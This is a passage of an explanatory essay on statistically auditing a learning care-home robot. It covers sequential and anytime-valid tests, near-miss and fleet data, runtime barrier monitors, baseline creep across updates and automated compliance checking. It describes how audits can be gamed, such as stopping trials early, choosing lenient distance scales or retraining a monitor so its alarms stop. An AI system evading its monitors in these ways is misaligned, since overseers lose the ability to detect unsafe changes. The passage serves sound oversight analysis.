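Suppose an update raises the care-home robot's breaches of the speed limit from 1 to 3 per 1,000 runs. A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as there is enough. Its score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each run by how many times more likely the result is at the new rate than at the old one. A breach multiplies the score by 3, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. The test stops and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

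If the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, which gives the test its 5% false-alarm level. If the rate has tripled, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013

per run. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, so the test takes about 2,300 runs on average. At 40 runs a day, that is just over eight weeks, with about seven breaches along the way.

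This figure is a best case because the test assumes both rates are known in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses a similar test, given the true rates, as a near-ideal benchmark for practical methods of comparing robot policies. An auditor doesn't know how bad an update is, so will usually need more runs.

If the maker updates the policy every week, each version makes only 280 runs. At the tripled rate, 43% of weeks would have no breach, and a test that restarted with every version would raise the alarm within the week only about 2% of the time. If the auditor instead let the score run on across updates, an alarm would still be valid evidence that some versions exceeded the old rate, but it would not show which ones or whether the current version was among them.

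When a robot learns on site, the auditor also may not know when the change happened. Months of good behaviour push the score far below 1, so a later rise in breaches must first bring it back up before it can trigger an alarm. Restarting the score regularly solves this but causes more false alarms. Eide and Holt suggest setting one of their alarms by its average run length, the average time between false alarms, which suits a monitor that never stops.

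### Looking at the data repeatedly

Many standard tests assume that the auditor decides in advance how many runs to collect and analyses them only once. If the home tested each week's runs separately at a 5% false-alarm level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting the data as they accumulate and stopping at the first alarming result also raises the error rate. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, notes that this effect underlies many common forms of p-hacking, in which researchers keep analysing until they get the result they want. A maker could similarly get a favourable result by ending a trial as soon as its new policy looked safe.

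Anytime-valid tests keep their false-alarm level no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop testing. The score in the last example has this property. Ma and Wu's gate lacks it, so it needs a fixed number of trials and fresh data for every retry. Changing the policy partway through a batch also invalidates the gate's result.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the idea while a robot is moving. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a system stays within a safe region. The monitor uses the robot's observed movements to collect evidence against the certificate. On a task with a vision-language-action model, evaluating the barrier took 0.42 milliseconds per step.

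The monitor depends on both the policy and the barrier, so an update to either can affect it. One simulated system in the paper never left its safe region, before or after the update, but still set off alarms until the researchers retrained the barrier. That repair was legitimate, but an auditor who sees alarms stop after an update should still check whether the robot improved or only the barrier changed.

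### Near misses and fleet data

Near misses are more common than breaches, so auditors can use them to detect a change sooner. If near misses rose from 10 to 30 per 1,000 runs, the same ideal test would need about 230 runs, or less than six days. Denney and Pai use this advantage in their indicators for earlier events and barriers.

Near misses are a good guide to breaches only if the two rise together, and learning can change that relationship. A robot that settles at 0.49 m/s beside residents will have many near misses with the speed limit and perhaps no breaches. One that has stopped noticing people in armchairs may go from normal passes to breaches without any near misses in between. The maker would have to measure the relationship again after a major update. *ARC*'s rule that a near miss suspends the robot also gives a busy home a reason not to report one. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt recognise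 a similar danger and set out how a suspended robot can regain its permission, so that operators have less reason to hide problems.

Pooling data from many robots also saves time. If 50 homes used the same policy, they would complete 2,300 runs in little more than a day. The test would still need about seven breaches on average, but they would be spread across different homes over a day instead of occurring in one home over eight weeks. Pooling therefore works well for gated updates and for fleets that share a policy, and it lets the maker withdraw a bad release before it causes many more breaches.

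Pooling the fleet's data works badly for robots that learn on site. If one of the 50 robots tripled its breach rate and the others stayed the same, the pooled rate would rise only from 1 to 1.04 per 1,000. The maker would need to examine each robot separately, which would again take eight weeks. Fleet data could still show that robots in homes with busy day rooms have more near misses, which would help the auditor decide where to visit first.

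### Who chooses the measure

The scale used to measure a robot's distance from the approved region can decide whether an alarm sounds. Suppose the approval covers an average clearance from armchairs of at least 0.8 m and up to 10% of deliveries through the day room. By June, the clearance is 0.6 m and 50% of deliveries go through the day room, so the robot is outside the region by 0.2 m and 40 percentage points. If one unit of distance stands for 0.1 m or 20 points, each deviation is 2 units and the combined distance is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. If the maker sets the unit at 0.4 m or 80 points, the combined distance is only about 0.7. If the alarm is set to sound above 1, it sounds on the first scale but not on the second, although the robot's behavior is the same.

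The choice of what to include in the measure matters just as much. A measure based on speed, clearance and breaches would give the seven o'clock linen round a distance of zero, because it doesn't record whether someone is washing. Eide and Holt acknowledge that *ARC-2* doesn't fully specify how to scale different quantities, handle missing data, combine readings over time or allow for uncertainty. They leave these choices to each site's authorisation, but a care home manager is unlikely to know enough statistics to make them.

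The maker would probably propose the measure. An independent assessor should approve it before anyone has seen data from the deployed robots, and carers and residents should be able to add to it. The scale should stay fixed between audits, or at least the auditor should recalculate old results whenever it changes.

Averages can also hide a rare collapse. Eide and Holt compare a system that averages 0.85 but once fell to 0.20 with one that steadily scores 0.60, and would set the permitted level by the worst confirmed result. They require confirmation because faulty sensor readings would otherwise, over a long enough period, reduce every robot's permission to nothing. This rule protects against rare collapses better than an average does, provided that a bad result can be confirmed without waiting for a second resident to be hurt.

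### Moving the baseline

After a new assessment, *ARC-2* replaces the old baseline with a new one. This is necessary if the home has changed, but it doesn't stop a large change from passing in small steps, and the legal definitions don't solve this problem either. If each update is allowed to make the robot's response to the fire alarm 2 percentage points less reliable, ten updates could take it from 98% to 78%. Eide and Holt require each new assessment to include the confirmed failures that led to it, but a slow decline may not produce such a failure until there is a fire.

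Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. One rule compares each update with the version first approved, and another compares it with the current version. In their simulations, performance regularly declined gradually under simple rules that didn't limit mistakes over the whole series of updates.

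Part of the reason is chance. If a maker submits 20 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Feng and colleagues' other rules limit the expected mistakes over the whole series, and they controlled the decline without blocking many useful updates. Ma and Wu similarly make each test stricter than the last, allowing a 3.0% risk of error on the first attempt, 0.76% on the second and 0.34% on the third, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

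One response to moving baselines is to keep the original March policy as a second reference, so that an update must be acceptable compared with both it and the current policy. This would catch the fire-alarm decline at the second or third update, if the tests were large enough to measure it. But comparison with the original alone can miss the loss of something the robot learned later. In an example by Ma and Wu, success at a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, which is still within 5 points of where it started. They therefore raise the reference whenever tests confirm that a new policy is at least as good.

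The original baseline also becomes harder to use as the home changes. A score from March, when few residents used wheelchairs, is a poor comparison for June. The maker can instead run the stored March policy and the new one in the same current situations, on a test floor if the March policy might be unsafe among residents.

### Computational compliance

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and change too fast for people to check by hand, and proposes an algorithm to automate the whole process. An "Inspector" compares the current system with the law and reports any defect, and a "Mechanic" then repairs the data, model or documents. These steps repeat until the Inspector finds no defects, and the system might pause if the repairs keep failing.

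On the care-home robot, the Inspector might find that the policy of 2 June drives too fast beside armchairs and trace the fault to 30 training examples. The Mechanic would remove those examples, retrain the policy and submit it for another inspection. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the maker ran the Mechanic, so that an outsider could check the robot without seeing all the maker's files.

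Marino and Lane have built neither the Inspector nor the Mechanic. Their paper sets out design goals and outlines a benchmark, which would consist of complete copies of AI systems, each with experts' verdicts on whether it complies. Researchers have made tools that check documents or test models, but the Inspector would have to examine everything together. It would also need a reliable way to verify information from untrusted suppliers. The Mechanic would need a full set of repair tools, and for some legal requirements nobody yet knows what a technical repair would look like.

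For robots, automation would remove less of the delay than Marino and Lane hope. They want repaired systems to be ready for automatic release, since waiting for a person would slow the correction. But a repair to the policy is another policy update, which must be tested. Software could check the files in seconds, but showing that a rare breach had become rarer would still take thousands of runs. As with any retraining guided by audit scores, someone would also have to hold back some tests for the final check.

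Marino and Lane accept that real grey areas in the law would threaten the approach, because the Inspector has to be trained and tested on agreed verdicts. Dignity in the care home is such an area, since an Inspector trained on a benchmark that recorded only one answer would learn to overrule any resident who disagreed.
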